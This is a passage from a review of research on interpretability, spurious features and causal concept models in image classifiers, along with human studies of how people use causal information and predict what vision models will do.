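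These names are more informative than a highlighted region would be, since wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same part of the picture. However, a feature can count as a "possible cause" even when a hidden common cause might explain the whole correlation. The 26 features also all describe the bird, so the analysis was almost certain to give an answer in terms of the bird. If the network relied on water behind the ducks or branches behind the sparrows, the analysis might have indicated that a cause was missing, but it could not have identified that cause.

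### Removing patches and darkening fur

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, need no list of names. They divide a picture into patches and look for the few that have the strongest causal influence on the classifier's answer. For a set of patches s, the strength is

I(Xₛ; Y | X₋ₛ) = H(Y | X₋ₛ) − H(Y | X)

where Y is the output, X the whole picture and X₋ₛ the patches outside s. H measures uncertainty, so the chosen patches are those whose removal leaves the answer most uncertain. Another network learns to choose them, and the method removes a patch by setting its pixels to zero.

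The formula assumes that pixels in one patch do not depend on pixels in another. This is routinely false in photographs, where a dog's head in one patch makes a dog's body likely in the next. Blacked-out patches are also unlike anything in ordinary training pictures, so the black squares themselves may cause part of the change in output.

Panda and colleagues then checked how often the classifier gave the same answer when it received only the chosen patches. For handwritten 3s and 8s, four of the 49 patches were enough in 95.3% of cases, compared with 94.2% for an earlier selection method and 86.8% for a simple saliency map. For photographs of birds and trucks, a fifth of the pixels reproduced the answer in 60% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two categories. Two fifths of the pixels reproduced it in 78% of cases, compared with 71% for the best competing method.

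They also see it as a strength of the method that the patches it chooses tend to cover the main object. This confuses explaining the classifier with describing the world. If a classifier recognises birds by the sky behind them, a correct explanation should highlight the sky, and a method that always highlighted the bird would be wrong about the classifier.

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a named property of a single picture in small steps. They tell an image-editing model to, for example, darken the fur, and gradually increase how strongly it follows the instruction. Their score is the average size of the change in the classifier's output per step. To test whether a score could be due to noise, they shuffle the order of the steps 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled score is at least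 as large.

Gradual edits can reveal effects that comparing only the two end points would miss. In their example, an age classifier might predict a higher age for a young person as brown hair turns grey, then a lower age again as the hair becomes platinum blonde. The first and last predictions could be the same even though hair colour had a large effect in between.

Penzel and Denzler trained one classifier on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, another on only dark cats and light dogs, and a third on only light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, the predictions of both biased classifiers changed and the ordinary classifier's did not. The scores for this picture were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so the score alone would have been a poor guide to which classifiers were biased. The gap was wider over all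 the test pictures of dark cats, where the biased classifiers scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the ordinary one scored 0.0015.

The method also detected a known problem in skin cancer datasets, where coloured patches (stickers on the skin) appear beside harmless moles. Pasting patches into pictures of melanoma changed the prediction of a classifier trained on such data to "harmless", with a score of 0.0053. The same type of network scored 0.0006 when trained without patches.

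One comparison tested how well the new score, saliency maps and related methods could predict whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the classifier trained on dark cats, the new score was right 84.3% of the time and the best other method 67.7%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the new score is calculated from the classifier's outputs during the edit, which is close to measuring what it has to predict, while the saliency methods used only the difference between two maps.

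Someone still has to think of a property, such as fur colour, before the method can test it. The edits can also fail or change something else, though a person can check the edited pictures. Penzel and Denzler suggest combining their method with others that search for properties.

### Finding the cue in the first place

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for such cues in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used an adversarially trained network, because the internal features of such networks tend to be easier to recognise. For each of 232 categories, they took the five features that contributed most to the network's answer. Five crowd workers per feature looked at the five pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and decided whether the feature marked the main object, a separate object or the background.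 Singla and Feizi called a feature *core* if most workers chose the main object, and *spurious* otherwise.

Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 categories. Fingers, for example, were a spurious cue for "band aid". In three categories (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. A follow-up test gives some support to the view that spurious features can be interpretable. Workers compared pictures that activated a spurious feature strongly with others that activated it less strongly, and for 152 of the 160 features, most workers agreed that the highlighted areas showed the same thing. The study did not test the core features this way, so it cannot show which kind is easier to recognise.

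To find out whether ordinary classifiers use these features, Singla and Feizi added mild noise to the highlighted areas and measured how much accuracy fell. This is an intervention on the picture, so it tests what causes the output. The clearest example is the drake, a male duck. A standard network recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise in any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in a core area, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

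In four standard networks, noise in spurious areas reduced accuracy about as much as noise in core areas. This effect could not be predicted from accuracy on unaltered pictures. One network recognised every ostrich and every triumphal arch in the unaltered pictures. With heavy noise in the spurious areas, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

"Core" here means that a feature lies on the object, so a dog's collar might well count as core. The search covers only features that one robust network uses and that a heat map can locate. Singla and Feizi note that it may miss cues such as gender or race. The 232 categories include those on which networks were most and least accurate, so the proportion of spurious features may differ in the rest of ImageNet.

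Workers in that study were asked directly about the location of each feature, one at a time. An engineer given a finished classifier may have no idea what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated that situation with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category. They confirmed that the classifier relied on this signal by adding it to pictures from other categories, which changed the answer to the marked category more than 85% of the time. The figure was below 10% for comparison classifiers without this flaw.

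When a picture contained the tag, saliency maps highlighted it, but they often did so even for classifiers that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one showing only the tag. With the simplest kind of map on the dog breeds, the similarity was 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. Seeing the tag highlighted therefore gave a person no good reason to conclude that it affected the answer.

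When the pictures contained no tag, the maps could not highlight it. The maps often differed between the two classifiers, but a difference in how they treat a dog's fur does not lead anyone to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the maps reliably showed that a classifier relied on the blurred background, and neither did TCAV, even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

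| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Showing influential training pictures lowered the rating of the sound classifier just as much, so it made people warier without helping them tell the two classifiers apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious classifier a median rating below 3. TCAV tests concepts chosen in advance, so it is most useful to people who already have a suspicion.

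This weakens the objection in practice. "It relies on grass" is a good interpretation, but users may not find it from the explanations they normally receive. The results give a reason for wanting a classifier restricted to causal features, because its users would have fewer hidden cues to look for. They don't show that such a classifier would be easier to understand, since nobody tested one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative finding is, arguing that some explanations made after training may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a way to compare types of explanation on that task.

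### Would the explanation survive retraining?

Even an explanation that seems to reveal a cue may be an accident of one training run. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured how stable explanations from many common methods are. They randomly split each dataset into training and test sets 100 times, trained a model each time and compared the resulting lists of most important features.

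One of their measures averages the overlap between two ranked lists at every length. If one run ranks nose, fur and ears highest, in that order, and another ranks fur, nose and grass, then the first features differ, the top two features are the same, and the top three have two in common. The overlaps are 0, 1 and 0.67, which average 0.56. Identical lists would score 1.

The explanations generally had low stability scores. On one genetic dataset, a method based on random forests scored over 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Models with similar accuracy often had very different stability. Gan and colleagues found no general association between accuracy and stability, and within most datasets the more accurate methods did not have more stable explanations. Simple models have explanations that are easier to read, but these were not reliably more stable.

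The study used only tabular data, some of which were measurements taken from images, such as the shapes of dried beans. It therefore provides little evidence about saliency maps for photographs. It also measured accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, so it does not test whether features that stay predictive when the environment changes have more stable explanations. At least for tables, the results show that good predictions are not a sign that an explanation will stay the same.

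Image models can be consistent without being accurate. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained several networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. The least accurate design gave highly consistent predictions when retrained from different random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.91. An explanation could be just as consistent and just as poor, although the 0.91 figure covers only predictions.

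*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) tested the stability of explanations for image classifiers using two detectors of AI-generated pictures. One uses a single internal direction to make its decision, and the other combines eight components. They were about equally good at separating real from generated images. Retraining barely changed the overall direction of either detector, with similarities of 0.989 and 0.963, where 1 means identical. But the eight components had an average similarity of only 0.289, even after each was matched with its closest counterpart, and the visual cues associated with them changed almost completely. An engineer who named each component would probably have to start again after retraining, although the detector would make much the same decisions.

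## Can a model built on named concepts answer "what if" questions?

An engineer who names a detector's components after training may have to name them again after the next training run. In a *concept-based model*, people choose the names before training, which then pushes parts of the network to match them.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the usual design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network, g, predicts a list of human-named attributes, or *concepts*, from the image x. Another part, f, computes the label from that list alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Older models of this kind needed people to annotate every image with every concept. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), vision-language models have since removed that requirement.

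Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best concept models graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. On the birds, the best concept model did worse, misidentifying the species in 19.9% of photographs compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

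People can also correct such a model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the bone spur score and get a new prediction. She can answer "what if" questions in the same way, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if the score for joint narrowing had been lower.

Koh and colleagues stress that this edit changes a number inside the model, not the patient's condition. The concepts also need not cause the label. If swelling correlates strongly with arthritis, a correct value for swelling improves the prediction, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

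### What a concept score can hide

A concept's name describes its score only if the score contains information about the named concept and nothing else. Researchers call any other information in the score *leakage*. Suppose a dog classifier has a concept "nose", and people read any score above 0.5 as "yes".

| Picture | "Nose" score |
|---|---|
| Nose and grass | 0.95 |
| Nose only | 0.85 |
| Grass only | 0.15 |
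| Neither | 0.05 |

The concept is right for every picture, but its score also contains information about whether there is grass, which f can use. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak.

Some training methods encourage leakage more than others. Koh and colleagues trained f on the true concepts in one version, and trained f and g together in another. Joint training adjusts the concept scores to reduce errors in predicting the label, so it favors scores that carry any extra information useful for that prediction. It reduced the error on bird species from 24.0% to 19.9%. Some of that gain may have come from leakage, but leakage would not show up in the accuracy of the concepts. The average concept error was 3.1% with joint training and 3.4% without.

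*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter design. An ordinary concept model predicts each concept from an internal score, and the stricter one also predicts each score from its concept. The "nose" scores above would be hard to predict this way, because an image with a nose could score 0.95 or 0.85. Leakage is now a research topic of its own, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites four papers with "leakage" in their titles.

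A score can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that the concepts in trained models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They also questioned joint training, which Koh and colleagues had favoured. However, their evidence came from explanation methods applied after training, and Adebayo and colleagues showed in tests on X-rays and dog breeds that several such methods can mislead.

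The way Koh and colleagues prepared the bird data raises a separate concern. If most crows in the collection had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. When a crow's wings are hidden, they are still labelled as black, and the network can get that label right by recognising the beak or the sort of field where crows gather. Rounding the score would not prevent this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the test pictures share them.

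### Two models that fit the data and disagree

Even with perfect concept scores, the question "what if he had not smiled?" has two meanings. It can mean changing the smile score and leaving the other scores alone, as Koh and colleagues' edit would. It can also mean what the model would have predicted if the man himself had not smiled, including everything else that would have changed as a result, such as his cheekbones, which a smile raises. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) study the second meaning in *From Black-box to Causal-box*.

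Their definition applies to a class of models, such as all those that compute the label from the same three concepts. Let V be the concepts, X the image and Ŷ the prediction. The class is *causally interpretable* for a question Q if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ in it,

P(V, X, Ŷ) is the same under M₁ and M₂ ⟹ Q has the same answer under M₁ and M₂

In other words, models that agree on all the data must also agree on the counterfactual. Here, a "model" includes both the classifier and an account of how the concepts arise in the world.

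Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses three concepts: smiling, high cheekbones and gender. It labels a face "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Suppose a photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Whether the classifier would still have labelled him attractive if he had not smiled depends on whether his cheekbones would still have been high.

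Two accounts of faces fit the data equally well:

- A person's cheekbones when smiling and when not smiling are separate matters of chance. They are high with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.
- 60% of people have a face that can show high cheekbones. A smile always brings them out, and without a smile they show in half of these people.

| | Smiling people with high cheekbones | Unsmiling people with high cheekbones | Chance that this man would keep his without the smile |
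|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chances | 60% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Suitable faces | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The second account gives a higher answer because the man's photograph shows that he has a suitable face. (Hwang and colleagues' technical report of May 2025 printed 0.2, but the probabilities it states give 0.3.) More photographs of the same kind would not show which account is right, because none of them shows the same face at the same moment both with and without a smile.

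The classifier is the same under both accounts. Its rule is short enough for anyone to work through, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense. But the data do not determine how this man's face would have changed.

The two accounts also agree about interventions, the second rung of the causal ladder. If nobody smiled, 30% of people would have high cheekbones under either account, and the classifier would call 30% of people attractive. The accounts give different answers only to the counterfactual question about one man.

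Even that question can be partly answered. If nothing else influences both smiling and cheekbones, the percentages in the table are compatible with any answer from 0 to 0.5, so the man's rating would have been at least as likely to change as to stay the same. This range does not satisfy the definition, which requires one exact answer.

Hwang and colleagues prove that a classifier working directly from pixels is not causally interpretable in this sense for any question. In their example, one such classifier responds to the smile and another to a hidden factor that always accompanies it. Both give the same answer on every photograph, but if the man had been made to stop smiling, only the first would have changed its answer. The proof assumes that we have only the recorded data. An auditor with access to the classifier could also run it on edited pictures, as is done in methods for measuring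 what causes an existing model's output.

### Which features can stay

Let W be the features that the question changes, T the features that the classifier uses, and ND(W) the features that W does not influence, directly or indirectly. Hwang and colleagues prove that the class is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

The classifier may therefore use the features in the question and any features they do not influence. For the question about smiling, it can keep smiling and gender but must drop cheekbones. It could also add age or hair colour. Applying the rule requires knowing what a smile influences, but not the rest of the causal graph.

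This requires care with features such as age. Smiling may change how old someone looks without changing their actual age. If the recorded "age" is an annotator's estimate from the photograph, smiling could influence it, and the feature would have to be removed.

When the criterion holds, the answer is

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t \ W) P(t | x)

where w′ is the new value of the features in the question and t runs over the possible values of the features used. The formula amounts to estimating the features from the picture, overwriting the ones in the question and running the classifier again. This is the edit that Koh and colleagues described. Dropping cheekbones removes the difference between editing the smile score and changing the smile.

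A question might change any of seven combinations of the three features. By the criterion, the full model, which uses all three, still has a determined answer for five of them. It fails only when the question changes smiling alone or smiling and gender together. It can answer "what if he had not smiled but his cheekbones had stayed high?", because that question specifies both smiling and cheekbones. Hwang and colleagues' conference poster says without qualification that existing models cannot answer their own counterfactual questions, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

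The model without the cheekbones feature can be used to answer all seven questions. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between causal interpretability and accuracy. Adding features can only reduce the set of answerable questions. For any list of questions, there is one largest permitted set of features, which contains every feature that passes the test for all the questions. Adding questions to the list can only shrink this set.

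The theorem compares sets of features but doesn't quantify how much accuracy a model will lose with a smaller set. If cheekbones add no predictive information once smiling and gender are known, the model can drop them without losing accuracy.

### Digits with bars and smiling celebrities

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on generated data, where the true answers were known. They made 60,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. The digit causes the bar, which appears above roughly nine in ten of the high digits (5 to 9) and few of the low ones (0 to 4). The colour matches the digit's group 60% of the time, but the digit does not cause the colour. They set the label to 1 if there was a bar or if the colour did not match the digit's group, then flipped 10% of the labels.

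Under these rules, a classifier that read all three features perfectly could reach at most 90% accuracy. Without the bar, the limit is about 85%, and with only the digit it is about 69%. In the experiment, the model with all three features was the most accurate, and the model with only the digit was the least accurate.

The models ranked differently on the question "what if the digit had been from the other group?" The most accurate model had a large error, because changing the digit may also change the bar. The model with digit and colour and the model with only the digit both answered correctly. All four models answered a question about colour correctly, because colour does not influence the other features. The results match the theory, as expected when the data follow its assumptions exactly.

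The other test used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities annotated with 40 attributes, including attractiveness. Hwang and colleagues assumed from common sense that smiling affects the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. Their model used only smiling and gender. One comparison model added cheekbones, and another added both cheekbones and open mouth.

Hwang and colleagues asked how each model would rate people's attractiveness if they had smiled. The model with two features consistently raised its ratings, while in the published examples the others often did not. They consider the increase consistent with human common sense.

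That is weak support because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows the true counterfactual ratings. Also, a classifier that depends only on two yes-or-no features has at most four different outputs, so its ratings will rise consistently as long as smiling raises the score for both men and women.

### A determined answer is not an understood model

The theorem assumes that the concepts are available and correct. Hwang and colleagues say that errors in estimating them will carry over into the answers. Leakage would also introduce errors. If the "gender" score also carried information about cheekbones, cheekbones would still influence the prediction through that score after being dropped as a feature. Hwang and colleagues trained the two parts of their models together, the arrangement that Margeloiu and colleagues questioned.

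A classifier can also be causally interpretable without giving informative answers. One that used only gender would pass the test for the question about smiling, but its answer would always be that a smile makes no difference. One that labeled everyone attractive would pass the test for every question.

The experiments did not test how easily people could understand the models. Someone might find "attractive if smiling or high cheekbones" just as easy to follow as a rule about smiling and gender. The theorem establishes when a question has one answer, but it doesn't show whether people would find that answer useful.

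The criterion also does not favour causal features. Whether it removes a feature depends on how the feature relates to what the question changes, regardless of whether the feature causes the label. In the digit experiment, the bar is a direct cause of the label, but the model must still drop it to answer questions about the digit. The dog classifier could keep grass as a feature if the question were "what if the dog had no nose?", because a dog's nose does not affect the grass. The criterion can therefore keep a spurious feature and remove a real cause, so the theorem does not support the claim that causal features are easier to interpret.

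### Building the causal links into the model

An engineer could also keep the cheekbones concept and model how smiling changes it. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues take this approach in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They object that ordinary concept models connect every concept directly to the label. A model that predicts lung cancer from both smoking and coughing could then predict that less coughing would reduce the risk of cancer.

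In their design, the concepts form a causal graph, and the network computes each one from its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ

where j runs over the direct causes of concept i. Another network sets the weights θ separately for every image. A person can follow the sum for one picture, but the next picture may have different weights, so the sum is not a fixed rule that anyone could learn.

The graph can come from experts or from an automatic procedure. In the automatic procedure, a language model proposes concepts, and a vision-language model labels the images with them. A causal discovery algorithm then adds the links that the data support. If the data don't determine a link's direction, the procedure queries a language model that has access to documents ten times, and uses the majority answer to set the direction or remove the link.

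De Felice and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated data from five well-known causal networks. For a network with 17 true links, the graph had 17 errors after causal discovery and 7 after the language model's corrections. For the largest network, with 66 true links, the graph had 22 errors both before and after the corrections. All five networks come from published work, so the language model's training data may have included some of the answers.

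They also compared accuracy. The last two columns of the table show results for predicting shortness of breath in simulated medical records from a small network called Asia. For the final column, they removed some of the concepts.

| Model | Faces | Birds | Chest X-rays | Asia | Asia, fewer concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0% | 60.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Ordinary concept model (linear) | 71.1% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
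| Causally structured model | 74.7% | 58.1% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The causally structured model matched or came close to the ordinary network on every task. De Felice and colleagues count its accuracy with fewer concepts as a strength, and explain that information from the input still reaches the prediction through the part that sets the weights. This is a drawback for a reader trying to understand the model, because if removing named concepts hardly affects accuracy, those concepts cannot account for much of what the model uses. The ordinary concept model lost 15 percentage points, which at least shows that it depended on its concepts.

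Another test measured what happens when a person corrects a concept. In the causally structured model, the correction also changes the concepts that depend on it, and accuracy on those concepts rose more than in the other models.

The ability to answer "what if" questions is not evidence of stability. Koh and colleagues say that concept models can be more robust when conditions change, but a test with coloured digits shows that a causal graph is not enough to ensure this. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in testing. Every model failed to tell odd from even because the part that reads the digit from the image had learned to depend on colour. This included the causally structured model, even though its graph had no link from colour to the answer. When the researchers supplied the true digit, that model reached about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement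 of any model.

De Felice and colleagues used Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect to measure whether attractiveness influenced who should get a job in an invented hiring scenario. In their graph, attractiveness affects hiring only through a concept called "qualified". Once they fixed that concept by hand, the effect fell to 0.0%, which none of the other models achieved. The graph guarantees this result because it contains no other path. However, the measure changes only the named concept, not the photograph. The weights still depend on the photograph, so attractiveness could influence the decision without passing through its own concept.

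These evaluations cover accuracy, the graph, corrections, bias and fairness. De Felice and colleagues conclude that their models are more interpretable, but they did not test this by asking people to interpret them. They leave counterfactual questions to future work and do not claim to have found the true equations behind the data. A model of this kind could give a definite answer about the man's smile because it contains an equation for cheekbones, but another equation that fits the data equally well might give a different answer.

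According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), an exact counterfactual answer requires a fully specified causal model of the concepts. With a partly specified model, the answer may be an interval, like the range from 0 to 0.5 for the man's cheekbones. Without either, the framework can answer only questions about interventions.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) does not need a causal model because it examines only the classifier. Its method, CCW-Net, trains and measures the share of the model's output attributed to each concept. It requires neither a hand-drawn causal graph nor pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. For the smiling man, the measurement could show how much the rating depended on his smile and how much on his cheekbones, but not what his cheekbones would have looked like without the smile.

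## Do people understand causal features better?

Most studies of causal features did not ask people to interpret the resulting models. Other experiments have tested people in ways that bear on whether they understand causal features better, but these usually address only part of the question. Psychologists have tested how people use causes to categorize things and make decisions. Computer scientists have asked people to predict what a vision model, or one part of it, will do.

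### Causes and category membership

In *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, Ahn and colleagues (2000) taught people about invented categories whose features formed a causal chain. One category was Roobans, animals that eat sweet fruit, which tends to make their feet sticky, which tends to let them climb trees. Participants judged animals that lacked one of the three features. They thought an animal that did not eat sweet fruit was the least likely to be a Rooban, and one that did not climb trees was the most likely.

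People give a cause more weight than its effect when they decide what belongs to a category, which is called the *causal status effect*. The effect also appeared when participants rated how good an example something was and when they sorted items freely. It was weaker when they judged how similar two things were, and its size depended on how plausible they found the causal relations.

*The Role of Causal Status versus Inter-Feature Links in Feature Weighting* (Marsh and Ahn, 2006) describes experiments by Rehder and Hastie (2001) and by Rehder (2003) that suggested a different account, in which people mainly check whether an item's features fit together as the causal links predict. For example, an animal that flies without wings breaks the link between wings and flight, but an animal that has no wings and cannot fly does not. As this account predicts, participants in Rehder's experiments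 rated items with none of a category's features above items with just one.

Marsh and Ahn suspected that the wording of the materials had affected earlier results. The materials described an invented ant whose blood is very high in iron sulfate, and described an ant without that feature as having "normal" levels. An ant that is normal in every respect may sound like a normal member of its species. To test this, they gave half of a group of 72 Yale undergraduates the original wording and the other half descriptions that replaced a missing feature with its opposite, such as blood very low in iron sulfate. The table gives average membership ratings for a chain of four features, with higher numbers for likelier members.

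| Features present | "Normal" wording | Opposite wording |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| All but the last effect | 51.7 | 68.9 |
| All but the third feature | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| All but the second feature | 43.6 | 54.6 |
| All but the first cause | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| None | 71.0 | 7.1 |

With the clearer wording, ratings fell steadily as the missing feature moved towards the start of the chain, and the item with no features had the lowest rating of the 16. The pattern was less clear when three features each caused a fourth. Items missing one of the causes averaged 63.3, and items missing the common effect averaged 60.3. Marsh and Ahn point out that an effect with several possible causes will seem more common in the category, which gives people another reason to expect it.

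These results give some support to the idea that causal features match the reasons people would give themselves, but they are only weak evidence that people would understand a classifier better. All the features in these experiments belonged to the category, and a feature counted as causal if it produced other features of the same animal. The experiments therefore compared causes with effects, and never with spurious features like the grass.

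Taken at face value, the causal status effect doesn't favor a feature like a dog's nose. Marsh and Ahn explain the effect by people's belief that a category has a hidden essence, the deepest cause of everything else about its members. For a dog, that essence might be its genes, which don't show up in a photograph, whereas its nose is near the other end of the causal chain, among the effects. Ahn and colleagues did find, however, that effects can help people retrieve information about causes they don't know.

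Giving a feature more weight is also different from understanding a model that uses it. Someone may believe that wings matter more than flight in deciding whether an animal is a bird. If a classifier relies on whether the animal is in the air, that person will wrongly predict its output for a penguin or a perched sparrow.

### Does causal information help people decide?

A more practical test is whether people do better at a task when someone tells them what causes what. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, ran four online experiments on everyday choices. In one, 1,718 participants advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. The options were a short walk every weekend, a healthy diet, seeing less of her friends, and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most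 direct cause of weight change. Some participants saw only the question, and others also saw a text or a diagram showing the causes of body weight.

The causal information made the answers less accurate. Without it, 88.8% of participants correctly chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the information as text and 80.1% of those who saw it as a diagram. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than people who said it had made no difference.

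Zheng and colleagues then asked about controlling type 2 diabetes, which most participants had never had to do. This time the diagram helped people who didn't have the disease.

| Decision | Correct without causal information | Correct with a causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Body weight, repeated with new participants | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
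| Managing diabetes, people without it, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Avoiding diabetes, people without it | 68.9% | 74.7% |

Only 23 people with type 2 diabetes answered the question about managing it, so the drop in their row could easily be due to chance. The gain in the last row was not statistically significant either, and it disappeared when the researchers included people who had read the causal information as text. The benefit for newcomers is therefore real for one question but may not extend to others, even on the same subject.

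Confidence moved in the same directions as accuracy. The share of participants who felt very confident about the weight question fell from 82.6% to 69.5% with the diagram. Among people without diabetes, the share who felt very confident about managing diabetes rose from 41.7% to 68.8%.

Participants could read the diagrams well enough. When Zheng and colleagues asked about invented machines, robots and aliens, about 80% of answers were correct. The researchers think people have trouble combining new causal information with beliefs they already hold. But experience alone can't explain this. On a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and the drop did not depend significantly on whether participants had made such investments or how much they thought they knew.

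Members of the same group later studied how people reasoned. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain each choice in their own words. Participants answered 61.6% of questions correctly without causal information, 53.5% when given it as text and 50.1% when given it as a diagram. Many raised factors that were not in the text or diagram, such as side effects or how hard it is to keep to a diet.

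People who read the causal text tended to do worse if they found that it partly matched their beliefs. Those who saw no match did better, perhaps because they ignored the text and used what they knew. Among people shown diagrams, those who had no strong beliefs and relied on the diagram alone did best. These are associations from an exploratory study that did not measure whether participants' beliefs were true.

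If the pattern carries over to classifiers, a causal account of a dog classifier could have the same problem as the diagram about body weight, because almost everyone already has beliefs about dogs. A causal account of a classifier for an unfamiliar kind of tissue slide might help a layperson, but a pathologist would be like the participants who already knew something about the subject. This is only an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't test classifiers.

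The experiments also did not compare causes of weight or diabetes with things that merely correlate with them. Participants received either causal information or none, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of causal content from the effect of having more to read. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kleinberg and Marsh in which information limited to the relevant causes improved decisions, while extra information made them worse. Both kinds of information in that study were causal, so the result favours short explanations over long ones.

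*Navigating decision space* (Arslan and Kominsky, 2025) compared causal links with statistical ones. In its first experiment, people explored branching series of choices and then tried to reach a target outcome in as few attempts as possible. For one group, each decision followed from the consequences of the one before, while for the other, successive decisions were linked only statistically. The group with causal links needed significantly fewer attempts. This suggests that people can find causal structure easier to use, at least when they are moving through a sequence of events, but a classifier that looks for noses does not present people with such a sequence.

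### Can people tell what a vision model will do?

Tests with image classifiers come closer to measuring interpretability as the ability to predict a model's decisions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Grad-CAM is a saliency map computed for a trained classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with *prototypes*, patches saved from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons as a decision tree.

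In the *agreement task*, participants saw one answer with its explanation and said whether they thought the answer was right. In the *distinction task*, they saw four answers for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one. Most participants knew little about birds, so Kim and colleagues used pictures of bird species and left out the species names. This made it hard to do the task just by recognising the bird.

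| Explanation | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Right answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong answers whichever explanation they saw. The last column covers only pictures the classifier got right, and guessing would score 25%. On pictures the classifier got wrong, participants picked the right answer 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

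Kim and colleagues also asked people to pick the answer that the classifier itself had given. With BagNet, participants did so only 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though it always chooses the answer with the strongest heat map. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%. So people can fail to identify a classifier's decision even when the explanation shows how it was made.

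The study bears directly on the argument that causal features are intelligible because they lie on the object. Kim and colleagues scored how well each Grad-CAM map located the object and compared the scores with people's responses. In the agreement task, the correlation between location score and confidence in the answer was close to zero, and they found no meaningful relationship in the distinction task either. In a version with everyday objects, telling participants what the picture showed slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led people to favour maps that lined up well with the named object, whether or not those maps belonged to the right answer.

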